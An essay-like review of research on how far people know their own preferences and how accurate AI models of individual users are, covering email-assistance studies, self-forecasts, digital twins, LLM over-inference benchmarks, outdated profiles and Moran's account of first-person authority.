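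Newell and Shanks (2014) offer another explanation of the stockings result in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*. A shopper who examines the pairs from left to right, and switches whenever the next pair seems at least as good, will often choose the rightmost pair. If she says she was comparing quality, she is telling the truth. Position influenced her only by determining which pair she examined last. So a person can accurately report what she was considering and still be unaware of what determined her choice.

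The timing of the question matters too. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) defended reports in which people say what they are thinking while they work on a task. They were more doubtful about general explanations given afterwards, because those require inference as well as memory. "I'm choosing this one because the other has no dates in it" is therefore more reliable than "I generally care about dates".

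### Which emails people want help with

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, tested this kind of explanation in a setting close to an assistant's. They used the language model GPT-5 to write 16 short scenarios in which a project manager receives a request by email or message, and the researchers then checked the scenarios. Each request was urgent or not, took much or little effort to answer, came from an important or less important sender, and was routine or novel. Fifty people who handle a lot of email at work each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and chose which message they would rather have an AI draft. They then ranked the four factors by importance.

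On average, people ranked urgency highest (2.06), followed by effort (2.18), but effort mattered most in the 750 choices. The researchers estimated how strongly people preferred help with each scenario, and this preference correlated at .597 with effort and almost zero with urgency. They then compared how well several simple rules predicted the choices.

| Rule | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Routine or novel | Choices predicted correctly |
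|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from the participants' rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Weights from the participants' choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |
| Always guess the commoner answer | – | – | – | – | 55.2% |

Lai and colleagues conclude that designers who rely on what users say about their preferences will be misled. The difference between the rankings and the choices is statistically significant, but it amounts to about 27 of the 750 choices. The rule with equal weights beat the one based on rankings by only about nine choices. The researchers also tested the best rule on the same choices they used to set its weights, which favours it. A model they trained on part of the data and tested on the rest got 60.5% right, so most of the best rule's advantage seems to be real.

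The claim that people had their priorities in reverse order is less certain. The average ranks of urgency (2.06) and effort (2.18) are nearly tied, and the survey listed urgency first, which may have led people to rank it higher. Participants who were comfortable with AI ranked effort slightly ahead, at 2.05 to 2.08, so urgency's overall lead came from the others. The rule based on rankings also gave everyone the same weights, so it didn't test whether each person's own ranking predicted that person's choices. A correlation near zero across 16 scenarios doesn't rule out a real effect either, because only a correlation of about .5 or more would have been statistically significant.

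The survey's wording is another reason for doubt, because it asked how important each factor was to whether an email was "worth drafting", without mentioning AI. Someone could sensibly think urgent emails most deserve an answer and still want AI help mainly with the laborious ones.

The participants also gave a reason for each choice as they made it, and a language model sorted these reasons into themes. About 20% mentioned urgency. Another 15% said the task was complex and 13% said it was too simple to need AI, so effort came up more often than urgency. In the survey afterwards, 66% of people mentioned urgency. Lai and colleagues take the increase as a sign of hindsight, but people could list several factors in the survey and named 2.8 on average, instead of one. As a share of everything people mentioned, urgency rose only from 20% to 23%.

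The main result, if it holds, is about people's reasons. Nobody in the study sent an email or used a draft. Lai and colleagues treat participants' choices as behaviour, but these were also self-reports, because participants were saying which of two messages they would want help with. The study therefore uses what people say about particular cases as the standard for checking what they say in general. Its best rule still got 39% of those particular choices wrong, and an assistant could have learned the answer by asking, "Do you want help with this one?" The result is evidence against building a user model from a settings page, but it doesn't support overruling someone who says she doesn't want help with the email in front of her.

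### Forecasts of behaviour

People's predictions of their own behavior err in a more consistent direction. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) describes studies in which students predicted whether they and their peers would do something admirable, and researchers then counted how many did.

| Behaviour | Said they would | Predicted for others | Did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
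| Vote in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperate in a laboratory game | 84% | 64% | 61% |

The students were much too optimistic about themselves and only a little too optimistic about everybody else. A forecaster can be wrong about how many people will vote and still be good at telling voters from non-voters. *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction* (Epley and Dunning, 2006) measured these two abilities separately in four experiments. Self-predictions had more bias than predictions about peers, meaning a larger gap between the average forecast and the actual rate, but they were better at discrimination, meaning telling who would do something from who wouldn't.

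It is uncertain how much better, if at all, people predict their own behavior than their peers do. In one voting study that Dunning describes, people's predictions about themselves correlated .51 with whether they voted. Predictions by peers who knew just five facts about a person's view of the election correlated .48. He concludes from the wider literature that peers' predictions correlate with behavior at least as strongly as people's own, and more strongly when the peers know the person well. For example, room-mates and parents predict how long students' romances will last better than the students do.

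Bias and discrimination matter differently to an assistant because it can correct the bias. Let $f$ be a forecast and $y$ the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

$$\overline{(f-y)^2} = (\bar f - \bar y)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(f-y).$$

The first part is the square of the bias. In the daffodil example, it is 0.16 (0.40²) for the students' forecasts about themselves and about 0.02 (0.13²) for their forecasts about others. The second part depends on how well the forecasts follow the differences between people. An assistant that has watched many users say "I will go every morning" can replace the promise with the share of such users who went. This removes the first part and keeps any information in the promise about who is more likely to go.

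The correction works only if the bias stays the same, and it often doesn't. Dunning describes a study in which students put their chance of helping someone who had spilled a box of jigsaw pieces at about 90%, whether they were alone or in a group of three. In reality, 50% helped when alone and 23% in a group. Subtracting 40 points would have corrected the predictions for students who were alone but left those for students in groups far too high. The students expected being in a group to make other people less helpful, but did not expect it to affect them. Dunning calls this "misguided exceptionalism", and it is a reason to be wary when a user says that the usual pattern won't apply to her.

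### Forecasts of enjoyment

A user who asks for a documentary because she expects to enjoy it is also making a forecast. *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues, 2009) reports a study of such forecasts by 25 women about to go on five-minute speed dates. Some women predicted how much they would enjoy the date after seeing the man's profile and photograph. Others made their prediction after seeing only how another woman had rated her date with him. The women who relied on the other woman's rating made errors about half as large. Most participants nevertheless believed that the profile and photograph would be the better guide.

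The sample was small, but a second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about another student's assessment of them, had a similar result. Both results support the approach of recommendation systems, which often predict a user's enjoyment from the ratings of people like her. With a trailer, as with a profile, she has to imagine the experience, while other viewers give their ratings after having it.

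Relying on a stranger's rating works only as far as people's tastes agree, and the participants were students at the same university. Someone who hates films that her contemporaries love would do better to trust her imagination. The experiment also compared two kinds of information available before the date. Once a woman had met the man, she could report how much she was enjoying his company, and a stranger's rating would not have been a good reason to contradict her.

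### Patients who predicted their own violence

People's forecasts about themselves can also beat a formula, even when the truth is unflattering. Skeem and colleagues (2013), in *The Utility of Patients’ Self-Perceptions of Violence Risk*, interviewed 86 psychiatric inpatients at high risk of violence. The interviewers completed two short risk-assessment tools for each patient. They also asked each patient to rate, from 0 to 5, how concerned the therapist should be that the patient might be violent in the next two months.

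The researchers followed up 63 of the patients two months after discharge, and ten of them had committed serious violence. The patients' own ratings had an AUC of .74, compared with .66 and .59 for the two tools and about .5 for guessing. Adding the patients' ratings to the tools improved the prediction significantly, but adding the tools to the patients' ratings did not.

Only ten patients were seriously violent, so these differences are uncertain, and the gap between .74 and .59 could plausibly have arisen by chance ($p$ = .13). When a rating of 3 or more counted as a warning, the patients' answers identified five of the ten, while one tool identified four and the other three. Such a rating had a likelihood ratio of only about 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the better tool at its own cut-off, so it was useful evidence but far weaker than a broken leg.

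The choice of patients also put the tools at a disadvantage. All the patients were 40 or younger, had a substance use disorder and had no current delusions. One tool's risk factors include youth, substance abuse and the absence of thought disorder, so those factors did little to distinguish one patient from another. That makes the comparison less fair to the tool in general, but closer to the question an assistant faces. Once a model has grouped a user with people who share her profile, what she says may be the only evidence of how she differs from them.

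The researchers learned about later violence mainly from the patients, along with treatment records. Patients who admitted a risk in hospital may also have been more willing to admit an assault afterwards, which would make the forecasts look more accurate than they were. Skeem and colleagues think this had little effect, because in earlier research friends and relatives had revealed only about 4% of violence that patients hadn't mentioned.

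### How the question, the motive and feedback affect accuracy

Before asking patients for the rating, trained interviewers talked with them about where they had been living, their relationships, recent violent incidents and how easily they became angry. This was meant to make patients think of violence as something specific that could happen, instead of an abstract wrong that they would naturally avoid. The interviewers then asked a question that defined violence and named a period. Skeem and colleagues doubt that patients would predict their own violence as accurately if a stranger simply asked them to, though the researchers didn't test this.

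An assistant could ask about a user's plans in the same way. Asking "How often will you go to the gym?" invites her to describe the person she hopes to be. The assistant could first ask which mornings she is free next week and what stopped her last time, so that she has to think about the circumstances people neglected in the jigsaw study before making a forecast. On matters of taste, it is often most useful to ask about the specific case, such as whether she wants this paragraph shorter, rather than whether she likes concise writing.

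People with something to gain from a false answer don't always give one. Skeem and colleagues cite a study in which some prisoners were told that their answers would affect decisions about their release, and others that the answers were only for research. The two groups admitted to past crimes at about the same rate. But the patients in the violence study were talking to researchers, and 85% had sought treatment voluntarily. They might have been less candid if a high rating had meant a longer stay. An assistant can't assume that people will answer as honestly when it is setting an insurance price as when it is planning a meal.

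People's wish to look good can distort what they say about themselves even when nothing depends on the answer. Lai and colleagues suggest that people cite urgency because it sounds more professional than admitting they want to avoid effort. They didn't test that explanation, but it would fit the students' optimism about charity and voting, and Vazire's results for intelligence. By the same reasoning, an unflattering report such as "I never finish long reports" deserves extra weight, because few people would say it to impress an assistant.

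There is little sign here that experience corrects people's mistakes about themselves. In her National Humanities Center essay, Vazire says that people's views of themselves change little when they get small doses of feedback about how others see them. In the email study, people who used AI often, or handled more email, were no better at identifying what drove their choices. Reminding people how they had voted didn't improve their forecasts in the Wisconsin experiment either.

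How much people learn about themselves from experience may depend on what it reveals. Someone who orders a dish finds out within minutes whether she likes it, but she can't learn from a day's correspondence whether she asked for help with a message because it was urgent or because it was hard to write. Lai and colleagues recommend that assistants show users the patterns in their own choices. A user who believes she asks for help because emails are urgent might revise that explanation after seeing that she asked for help with nine difficult emails and one urgent one, or she might point out that the urgent emails that month were all easy.

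## How accurate models of individual users are

An assistant that follows its own prediction over a user's report assumes that the prediction is more likely to be right. Researchers can test that assumption for behaviour that leaves a record. Turnout registers show who voted, and a ticket stub would show whether Professor X went to the cinema. No such record exists for what a person prefers, so anyone comparing a model's prediction with a user's report first has to choose which outcome will count as the right answer (the criterion).

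### What counts as the right answer

Suppose a film service predicts that a user would prefer a comedy to a documentary, but she says she would prefer the documentary. Four kinds of evidence could show whether the prediction or her report is right.

| Criterion | What the evidence might show | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A later choice | She plays the comedy on Friday | She may be tired, or the comedy may be at the top of the screen |
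| Later satisfaction | She gives the comedy three stars out of five | She can't rate the documentary she didn't watch |
| A considered judgment | After reading about both films, she wants the documentary | Her answer may depend on what she read |
| A repeated answer | A month later, she says she would rather watch the comedy | She may have changed her mind |

All four results could come from the same woman. Her choice and her repeated answer support the prediction, her considered judgment contradicts it, and her three-star rating of the comedy is inconclusive. A company would count the prediction as a success if it scored its model against clicks, but as a failure if it asked users for their considered opinion.

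*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons not to automatically trust people's choices over their statements about what they value, even though statements are easier to make. People may say that relationships matter more to them than income and then take the better-paid job, but inattention and weak self-control also affect what people do. Someone who thinks life is priceless can still forget to wear a seat belt, and that would be poor evidence that she doesn't value her life.

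Most studies of user models take people's own answers as the criterion, and compare the model's accuracy with test-retest consistency, which is how often people give the same answer again. A model can't show by this method that it knows someone better than she knows herself, because her answer is correct by definition. But it could predict one of her answers better than another of her answers does. Suppose a question has two options and she gives her usual answer with probability $a$, which is more than a half but less than 1. If her slips are independent, two of her answers agree with probability

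$$a^2 + (1-a)^2,$$

whereas a model that always named her usual answer would match any one of them with probability $a$. The model's figure is higher by $(2a-1)(1-a)$. If $a$ is 85%, she repeats herself about 74% of the time and the model matches her 85% of the time.

Test-retest consistency, or how consistently people give the same answers when asked again, is not an upper limit on a model's accuracy, although researchers often report accuracy as a percentage of it. If a model exceeded it, that would be a reason to treat one surprising answer from a user as a slip. Even then, the answer would be judged a slip by comparing it with the user's other answers.

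### Preferences that form during the conversation

Sometimes a user has no settled preference for a model to predict. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, give the example of someone buying her first hiking boots. She can state her size and budget, but she has never heard of lug depth, a feature of the sole that affects which terrain the boots are safe on. Asking how deep she wants the lugs won't help until somebody explains why the depth matters.

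Their model of such users, CoPref, represents the features a person could care about as a set $\mathcal{F}$. The features on which she has formed a preference by turn $t$ of the conversation are a subset $S_t$, which starts small. CoPref sorts the features into three kinds, following a distinction from information economics:

- **Search features**, such as price, need only a question, because she already knows what she wants.
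- **Experience features** need examples, because she recognises what she likes when she sees it.
- **Credence features**, such as the difference between two fabrics, need an explanation.

A feature is added to $S_t$ when the assistant mentions it in a way that suits its kind. A feature's kind can vary from person to person; for example, an experienced hiker may already have a view on lug depth.

Saracay and colleagues tested these ideas on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. The researchers asked each person about ten features, and participants could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody answered all ten straight away. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. However, the researchers counted any written preference and didn't check whether people still held it later.

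The researchers also built a shopping benchmark, CoShop, with 100 simulated users each for clothes, films and books. Each simulated user represents a real customer, and the target is the last item that customer bought or rated highly. An assistant talks with the user for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The simulated user then chooses one, judging only by the features it has learned to care about, and the assistant succeeds if the chosen item is the target.

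Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but the user picked the target only 27.6% of the time when the preferences had to emerge in conversation. None of the five models exceeded 56% in any domain. GPT-5.2 reached 57.0% when questions alone could bring out every preference, and 27.7% when some preferences needed examples or explanations. The assistants asked many questions but never explained a technical feature unprompted.

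Giving the models a record of the user's past purchases or ratings did not make up for this. Saracay and colleagues tried it with two of the models and describe the gains as minimal, but their published figures show losses. Averaged over the three domains, the success rate of GPT-4.1 mini fell from 36% to 24%. The record should have helped, because the researchers had used it to work out which features each simulated user already understood.

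In CoShop, a right answer still exists before the conversation starts, since every target is something a real customer chose. A real first-time buyer may have no such target. She may want deep lugs if an assistant says they improve grip, but not if it says they add weight. A model that predicted "deep lugs" would then be predicting the effect of the assistant's explanation. *AcCoRD* (2026), another shopping benchmark, includes "triggered" preferences, which are for unusual options that a user would be unlikely to think of unprompted. When a user expresses such a preference, her earlier behaviour is poor evidence against it, because she had never considered the option.

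### Simulating people from interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed test of models of individuals. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, asking about their life story and their views on society. Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, completed a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

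The researchers simulated each participant by putting what that person had said, except the answers to be predicted, into a language model's prompt and telling the model to answer as that person would. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. The table compares the simulations with a baseline that predicts the sample's most common answer for everyone, or the sample's average where answers are numerical.

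| Source of the prediction | Survey answers correct | Average error on personality (1–5 scale) | Average error in the games (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer or average | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
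| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

An earlier version of the study is known for reporting that simulations matched participants' answers about 85% as well as participants matched their own when asked again. On that scale, the current simulations reach 87% with the interview alone and 92% with the survey answers added. But always giving the most common answer reaches 75% without using any information about the individual. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and participants' own consistency a simulation closes. The interview closes half of it, and the interview and survey answers together close two-thirds.

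The improvement came from people's accounts of themselves, so the study is hard to use as evidence for trusting a model over a self-report. Like a formula applied to MMPI answers, the model combined what people had said about themselves to predict something they hadn't yet said. Demographic facts improved accuracy by about one percentage point over guessing the most common answer, and a self-written paragraph improved it by less than half a point. A short profile in an assistant's memory may contain little more than that paragraph did.

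The model often inferred people's answers. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

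The interviews did not help in the economic games, where participants decided how much money to keep, share or risk. No simulation predicted their choices clearly better than the sample average did. The simulations with the most information also captured differences between people less well than the simulations with only demographic facts, apparently because they overestimated how rationally people pursue their own earnings. What people say about their values in a two-hour interview may be a poor guide to what they do when money is at stake, or the language model may be bad at inferring one from the other.

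In all three columns, an assistant that had asked a participant the same survey questions twice, two weeks apart, would have predicted one set of answers from the other better than the simulation did. Models trained on other participants' answers to the same questions came closer, with the best reaching 75.2%, but none matched the participant's own answers. After designing the study and collecting the data, three of the researchers co-founded a company that develops simulations of human behaviour.

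### Accuracy about groups and accuracy about one person

A second large project, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), collected answers to more than 500 questions from 2,058 Americans and used them to build "digital twins", or simulations of particular people. The questions covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences, classic experiments on judgment and a set of prices (*Synthetic Personalities*, 2026). The twins were 71.7% accurate on questions not used to build them. That is nearly 88% of the participants' own consistency, which implies that the participants were about 82% consistent.

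That sounds close to the results from interviews, but the full twins were not significantly more accurate than twins given only 14 demographic facts. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared the two across 164 outcomes, using the same people's data. The hundreds of extra answers given to the full twins did improve the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, but it remained modest. The twins' average answer also differed significantly from the human average on 105 of the 164 outcomes.

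A model can predict a person's answers accurately without knowing anything about that person, because people agree about many things. Suppose a survey asks people whether they like holidays and whether they like queues. A model that predicts yes to holidays and no to queues for everyone will match nearly everyone's answers, but it can't identify the few people who dislike holidays. Psychologists measure these two abilities separately, using a profile correlation between predicted and actual answers across the questions for one person, and an item-level correlation across the people for one question. An assistant needs a high item-level correlation to predict how a user differs from others.

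Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both accuracy and correlation for twins built from the same dataset with several language models. Average accuracy over 17 tasks was between 67.8% and 72.0%, in line with the original result, and the profile correlations were medium to large. The item-level correlations were mostly below .30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than a random baseline.

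The twins were least like people in scenarios where many people go against textbook advice. In one scenario about a vaccine, roughly 45% of people typically refuse it, but the twins from five language models refused it in between 0.2% and 9.4% of cases. An assistant using such a model would fail to predict nearly every refusal, and would be wrong to treat a user's answer as a mistake when she said she would refuse.

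Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement*, which examines whether twins could replace some participants in experiments. They point out that shuffling the twins' answers among the participants would not change the group's average or the distribution of answers. Twins can therefore reproduce a group perfectly and contain no information about who said what. They can also be biased, as people's forecasts about themselves often are, and still distinguish well between individuals.

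Wang and colleagues used the twins to recreate 12 behavioural studies. The twins could reproduce average effects but were little help in identifying which individuals differed from the average. The researchers then tried a study of what Democrats and Republicans think the other side believes about them, an easier case because knowing a participant's party should help. Newer language models and fuller descriptions of the participants improved some measures, but they didn't reliably reduce the number of people a researcher would have to ask.

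Rich data most likely helped Park and colleagues so much more because it was more relevant to what they were predicting. An interview about someone's life and opinions bears directly on a survey of attitudes, while a personality test is little help in predicting how she will judge an unfamiliar probability puzzle. When Zhang and Ma predicted answers to a personality questionnaire, a selection of closely related questions worked nearly as well as everything known about the person. For an assistant predicting where its user wants to go in August, three exchanges about holidays are probably more useful than a hundred about code.

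A model that is accurate only about groups is still useful for choosing sensible defaults for users the assistant knows nothing about. It is of little use once a user says she differs from the group. The model can be right on average about people with her profile and still be wrong about those who say it doesn't fit them, just as a model that is calibrated overall can be miscalibrated for a subgroup.

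### Choosing between life stories

A 2026 study seems to show a language model predicting what people want better than people do. Abdel Haq and colleagues wrote 28 short life stories, each covering a person's work, family, income and death. They varied details such as income and age at death. A broadly representative sample of 2,907 Americans read pairs of stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs, either immediately or after reasoning. The researchers then measured how well various choices predicted one person's choice. The table gives the correlations, and the agreement rates for GPT-5.4 follow from these.

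| Predictor of one person's choice | Correlation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's choice | .22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, choosing immediately | .33 | about 66% |
| GPT-5.4, choosing after reasoning | .36 | about 68% |
| The same person's choice about four weeks apart | .49 | 74% |

GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, but worse than the first person's own choice on another occasion. Abdel Haq and colleagues say it would be wrong to conclude that language models know our preferences better than we do. They say GPT-5.4 beat the other person because it was more consistent and tended to choose what most people would, whereas another person has her own tastes.

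They separate these influences with a simple model in which each person sometimes follows her true preference and otherwise picks at random. The test-retest results imply that people picked at random about 30% of the time. After allowing for that, on average 80% of people truly preferred the more popular story in a pair. GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in an estimated 86% to 92% of pairs, which is close to the limit for any predictor that makes the same prediction for everyone.

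The model could have done better only by predicting how individuals differ, which it failed to do. Adding each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children did not meaningfully improve its predictions, and neither did then adding that person's answers to eight questions about matters such as risk, work and money.

The same estimates show when an assistant should believe a user who chooses the story most people reject. Someone who picks at random 30% of the time names the story she truly prefers 85% of the time, so her choice has a likelihood ratio of 85 to 15, or about 5.7. If 80% of people prefer the other story, the odds against her claim start at 4 to 1, and her answer raises the probability that she belongs to the minority to about 59%. The assistant should follow the prediction only when more than 85% of people share the majority's preference. This calculation favours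 the model by treating GPT-5.4 as always right about the majority. It also assumes that a user who volunteers a preference is as careless as a paid survey respondent.

Consistency can also hide a bias. When GPT-5.4 chose immediately, the order of the stories affected its choices about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. The criterion was what people said they would want, because nobody in the study actually lived either life afterward.

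### Claims that go beyond the evidence

A simulation in a study has hours of relevant material, but an assistant often has only a few passing remarks and may guess the rest. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measured this with a benchmark called MirageBench. It gave 12 language models three facts about each of 150 invented users, such as that one is a software engineer, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that spilled his coffee. The models then did six tasks for each user, including suggesting a birthday gift, writing a dating profile and describing the user's home. Their answers contained 143,616 claims about the users, which another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted into four categories.

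| Category | Meaning | Example | Average share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the user said | He enjoys climbing, from his remark that the climbing was amazing | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | Takes one common-sense step | She may be a night owl, from watching anime until 4 a.m. | 32.5% |
| Stereotype | Relies on a group the user belongs to | His flat is modern and functional, because he is an engineer | 10.5% |
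| Fabricated | Has no basis in the facts | He is looking for a partner who shares his love of adventure | 31.1% |

Sun and colleagues call the last two categories over-inference, and 35% to 49% of the models' claims fell into them. A human labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels and gave the same label as the judge for 90% of them.

An over-inferred claim may still be true. The engineer, for example, may well live in a modern flat. The judge had to assign the category from the three facts alone, so a claim could match the rest of the user's invented profile and still count as fabricated. The figures therefore measure how often the models made claims that went beyond their evidence, rather than how often they were wrong.

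The "stereotype" category also resembles ordinary statistical prediction. If 60% of engineers lived in modern flats, a forecaster could reasonably give this engineer a 60% chance of living in one. The models did worse because they stated the guess as a fact, without data on how many engineers live in modern flats. If such a claim enters the user's profile without a probability, the assistant may later rely on it as much as on something he told it.

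The tasks themselves account for some of the over-inference. Describing a stranger's home from three facts requires inventing details, and 57.8% of the claims in those descriptions were over-inferred, compared with 27.0% for gifts. The models mostly stayed within the evidence when the researchers just asked them to list what they could infer and explain why, and the judge found fault with 0.7% to 4.6% of those claims.

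MirageBench also tested calibration by having each model classify its own claims after each task. The small model Qwen3-8B put 13.0% of its claims in the two over-inference categories, while the judge put 48.7% there. Kimi-K2.5 put 58.2% of its claims there, while the judge put 43.1%. Across the 12 models, those that admitted to less over-inference tended to do more of it ($\rho$ = −.60), though with so few models the true correlation could be about zero. Most models identified their own worst responses moderately well. An assistant's doubts about its profile of the user are therefore useful for deciding which entries to check first, but its overall confidence is not a reason to believe it over the user.

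The premise that the model is better calibrated than the user has more support when the prediction is about recorded behaviour. Park and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a model with a record of someone's everyday computer use can predict her later behaviour with calibrated confidence. People tend to be too optimistic when they predict their own behaviour, so a log may well be a better guide than the user's own forecast to whether she will open the attachment. That advantage may not extend to whether she wants the attachment.

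### Profiles that were once right

In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues tracked what the models remembered about two invented users over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 ended with an average of 125 inferred attributes per user. The five models that added attributes fastest removed 0.4% to 5% of them each round. Two others dropped 70% to 82% each round, largely replacing their memories.

The instructions told the models not to remove an entry unless a new message directly contradicted it, which encouraged them to let entries accumulate. The models could still correct contradicted entries, but the researchers found no case in which one did. In their example, GPT-5.5 noted an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept it after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun" in the seventh. The two don't directly contradict each other, since she might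 have visited cities before for work. With only two users and examples as mild as this one, the pilot gives a reason to test deployed assistants more than it measures how they behave.

An entry can also be well supported when the assistant stores it and wrong a year later. Suppose an entry has a 90% chance of being right when it is new, and that 2% of users a month change in a way that makes it wrong. After $n$ months, its chance of still being right is

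$$0.90 \times 0.98^{\,n},$$

which is 80% after six months and 55% after two years. A user who contradicts the new entry needs to provide evidence with a likelihood ratio above 9 to bring it below 50%. Two years later, a ratio of about 1.2 is enough. An assistant that stores "90%" without a date will go on demanding the stronger evidence.

Studies of digital twins provide little evidence of how quickly profiles become outdated. Park and colleagues collected the interviews and survey answers in the same wave, so their simulations used recent information. They retested people after two weeks because few attitudes should change in that time. For 108 of 131 questions, answers were more consistent over those two weeks than in earlier research that followed people over several years. Accuracy measured on a new profile is therefore likely to overstate how accurate the same profile will be a year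 later.

Telling a model that time has passed may not be enough to correct this. Zhang and Ma used a survey that followed people through the COVID-19 pandemic, and gave language models different dates and news from the period. The models usually recognised the dates, but their accuracy barely changed. DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy stayed between 76.5% and 77.0% whatever the date and news. Either people's answers depended little on the news, or the models failed to work out how the news affected those answers.

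A broken-leg report usually announces a change that puts several entries in a user model in doubt at once. Suppose an assistant has learned over 18 months that a nurse on night shifts wants quick meals, late reminders and no calls before noon. She then says she has moved to a day job. Those entries were accurate, and a check last month would have confirmed them, but they all depended on the night shifts and are now in doubt. Her taste in music and her shellfish allergy are unaffected. Sun and colleagues recommend that assistants record whether the user stated each entry or the model inferred it, and from what evidence. The assistant could use that record to find the entries that depended on the night shifts. Without her report, it would have to wait weeks for evidence of her new routine to outweigh 18 months of evidence of the old one.

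## Whether a stated preference is evidence or a decision

A user has given up meat five times, and each time she started eating it again within two months. This morning she tells her assistant, "I am giving up meat." If the assistant treats her sentence as a measurement, it multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio and arrives at, say, a 20% chance that she will still be off meat in six months. Several philosophers think this misinterprets her sentence, because she was making a decision rather than describing a fact about herself that the assistant could check against her record.

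The same may be true of much smaller statements. If a user's "I want the long summary" is a decision, an assistant that replies with statistics about her reading habits is answering a question she didn't ask.

### Making up one's mind

The philosopher Richard Moran gives the fullest version of this view in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). He points out that "I don't know what I want" can mean two things. The speaker may suspect that she has a hidden desire and look for signs of it, in which case Moran calls her question theoretical. More often she is still choosing, and he calls her question deliberative. She answers a deliberative question by making a decision, and until she does, there is no settled answer for anyone to discover.

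Beliefs work in a similar way. In an example Moran borrows from Gareth Evans, if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about the world, not about yourself. Many desires also depend on the reasons a person sees for them. Someone who wants to change jobs will normally stop wanting to when she learns that the new job involves more heavy lifting. Hunger doesn't respond to reasons in this way. Moran thinks most of the desires people act on are like the wish to change jobs, although people seldom reach them by explicit reasoning.

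His argument, applied to an assistant's user, runs as follows:

1. Many of a person's wants depend on what she thinks there is reason to want.
2. When someone asks her about such a want, she ordinarily answers by considering those reasons, not by observing herself.
3. If her thinking governs the want, her conclusion makes it true that she wants the thing, and is more than a sign that she does.
4. Someone who predicts the want from her record can't reach that conclusion for her.
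5. So her statement about what she wants has a standing that nobody else could acquire by knowing more about her.

First-person authority is the special standing people ordinarily give to someone's statements about her own mind. McGeer (2007) describes the common-sense explanation: a person has immediate access to her own states, while everyone else has to infer them. If that were the whole explanation, a sufficiently accurate user model could take over the authority. Moran imagines someone who has perfect access to her own states, as if by telepathy. She can report instantly and without error that she feels betrayed by someone, but thinking about whether he did betray her doesn't change the feeling. Moran argues that she knows her feeling only as she might know a stranger's. An assistant might likewise tell a user, correctly, that she still wants steak, but she would have to decide whether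 to eat it.

When a user who has relapsed five times says "I am giving up meat", she is stating a decision she reached by thinking about animals or her cholesterol. Her relapses don't show that she hasn't made that decision. But if she adds "and I don't even fancy it any more", she is reporting an appetite, which doesn't depend on what she has decided, and her relapses are a fair reason to doubt that report.

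The third premise is the easiest to attack. Moran himself describes a patient in therapy who accepts, on the evidence, that she feels betrayed, while judging that nobody betrayed her. In discussing his book, the philosopher Lucy O'Brien distinguishes the authority of "knowing best" from the authority a person has when a matter is up to her, and finds it unclear how exactly agency gives someone knowledge of her own mind. An assistant faces a practical version of O'Brien's question, because it can't tell whether a user's thinking determines what the user wants.

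In *Self-Ignorance*, Schwitzgebel accepts that people can speak for their trivial or narrow attitudes, such as preferring vanilla ice cream to chocolate on a particular occasion, but doubts that they can speak for their central values. His example is Ralph, a professor who sincerely argues that men and women are equally intelligent, yet is more surprised when a woman makes a good point than when a man does. Schwitzgebel says that he too claims to value family over work, then leaves for work early and comes home late. If values consist partly in how people act and react, a spouse may judge them better than the person does. This suggests that the user who is giving up meat can speak with authority about tonight's dinner, but with less about being someone who puts animals first. Most requests to an assistant are closer to choosing a dinner than to describing a central value.

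### Deciding against the odds

Moran borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. If the gambler treats his resolution as evidence of whether he will gamble that evening, it looks weak, because it is only as strong as his continuing commitment to it. He can evade responsibility by dismissing his history and declaring a fresh start, or by using that history as an excuse and telling his family that they know the probabilities as well as he does and can plan accordingly.

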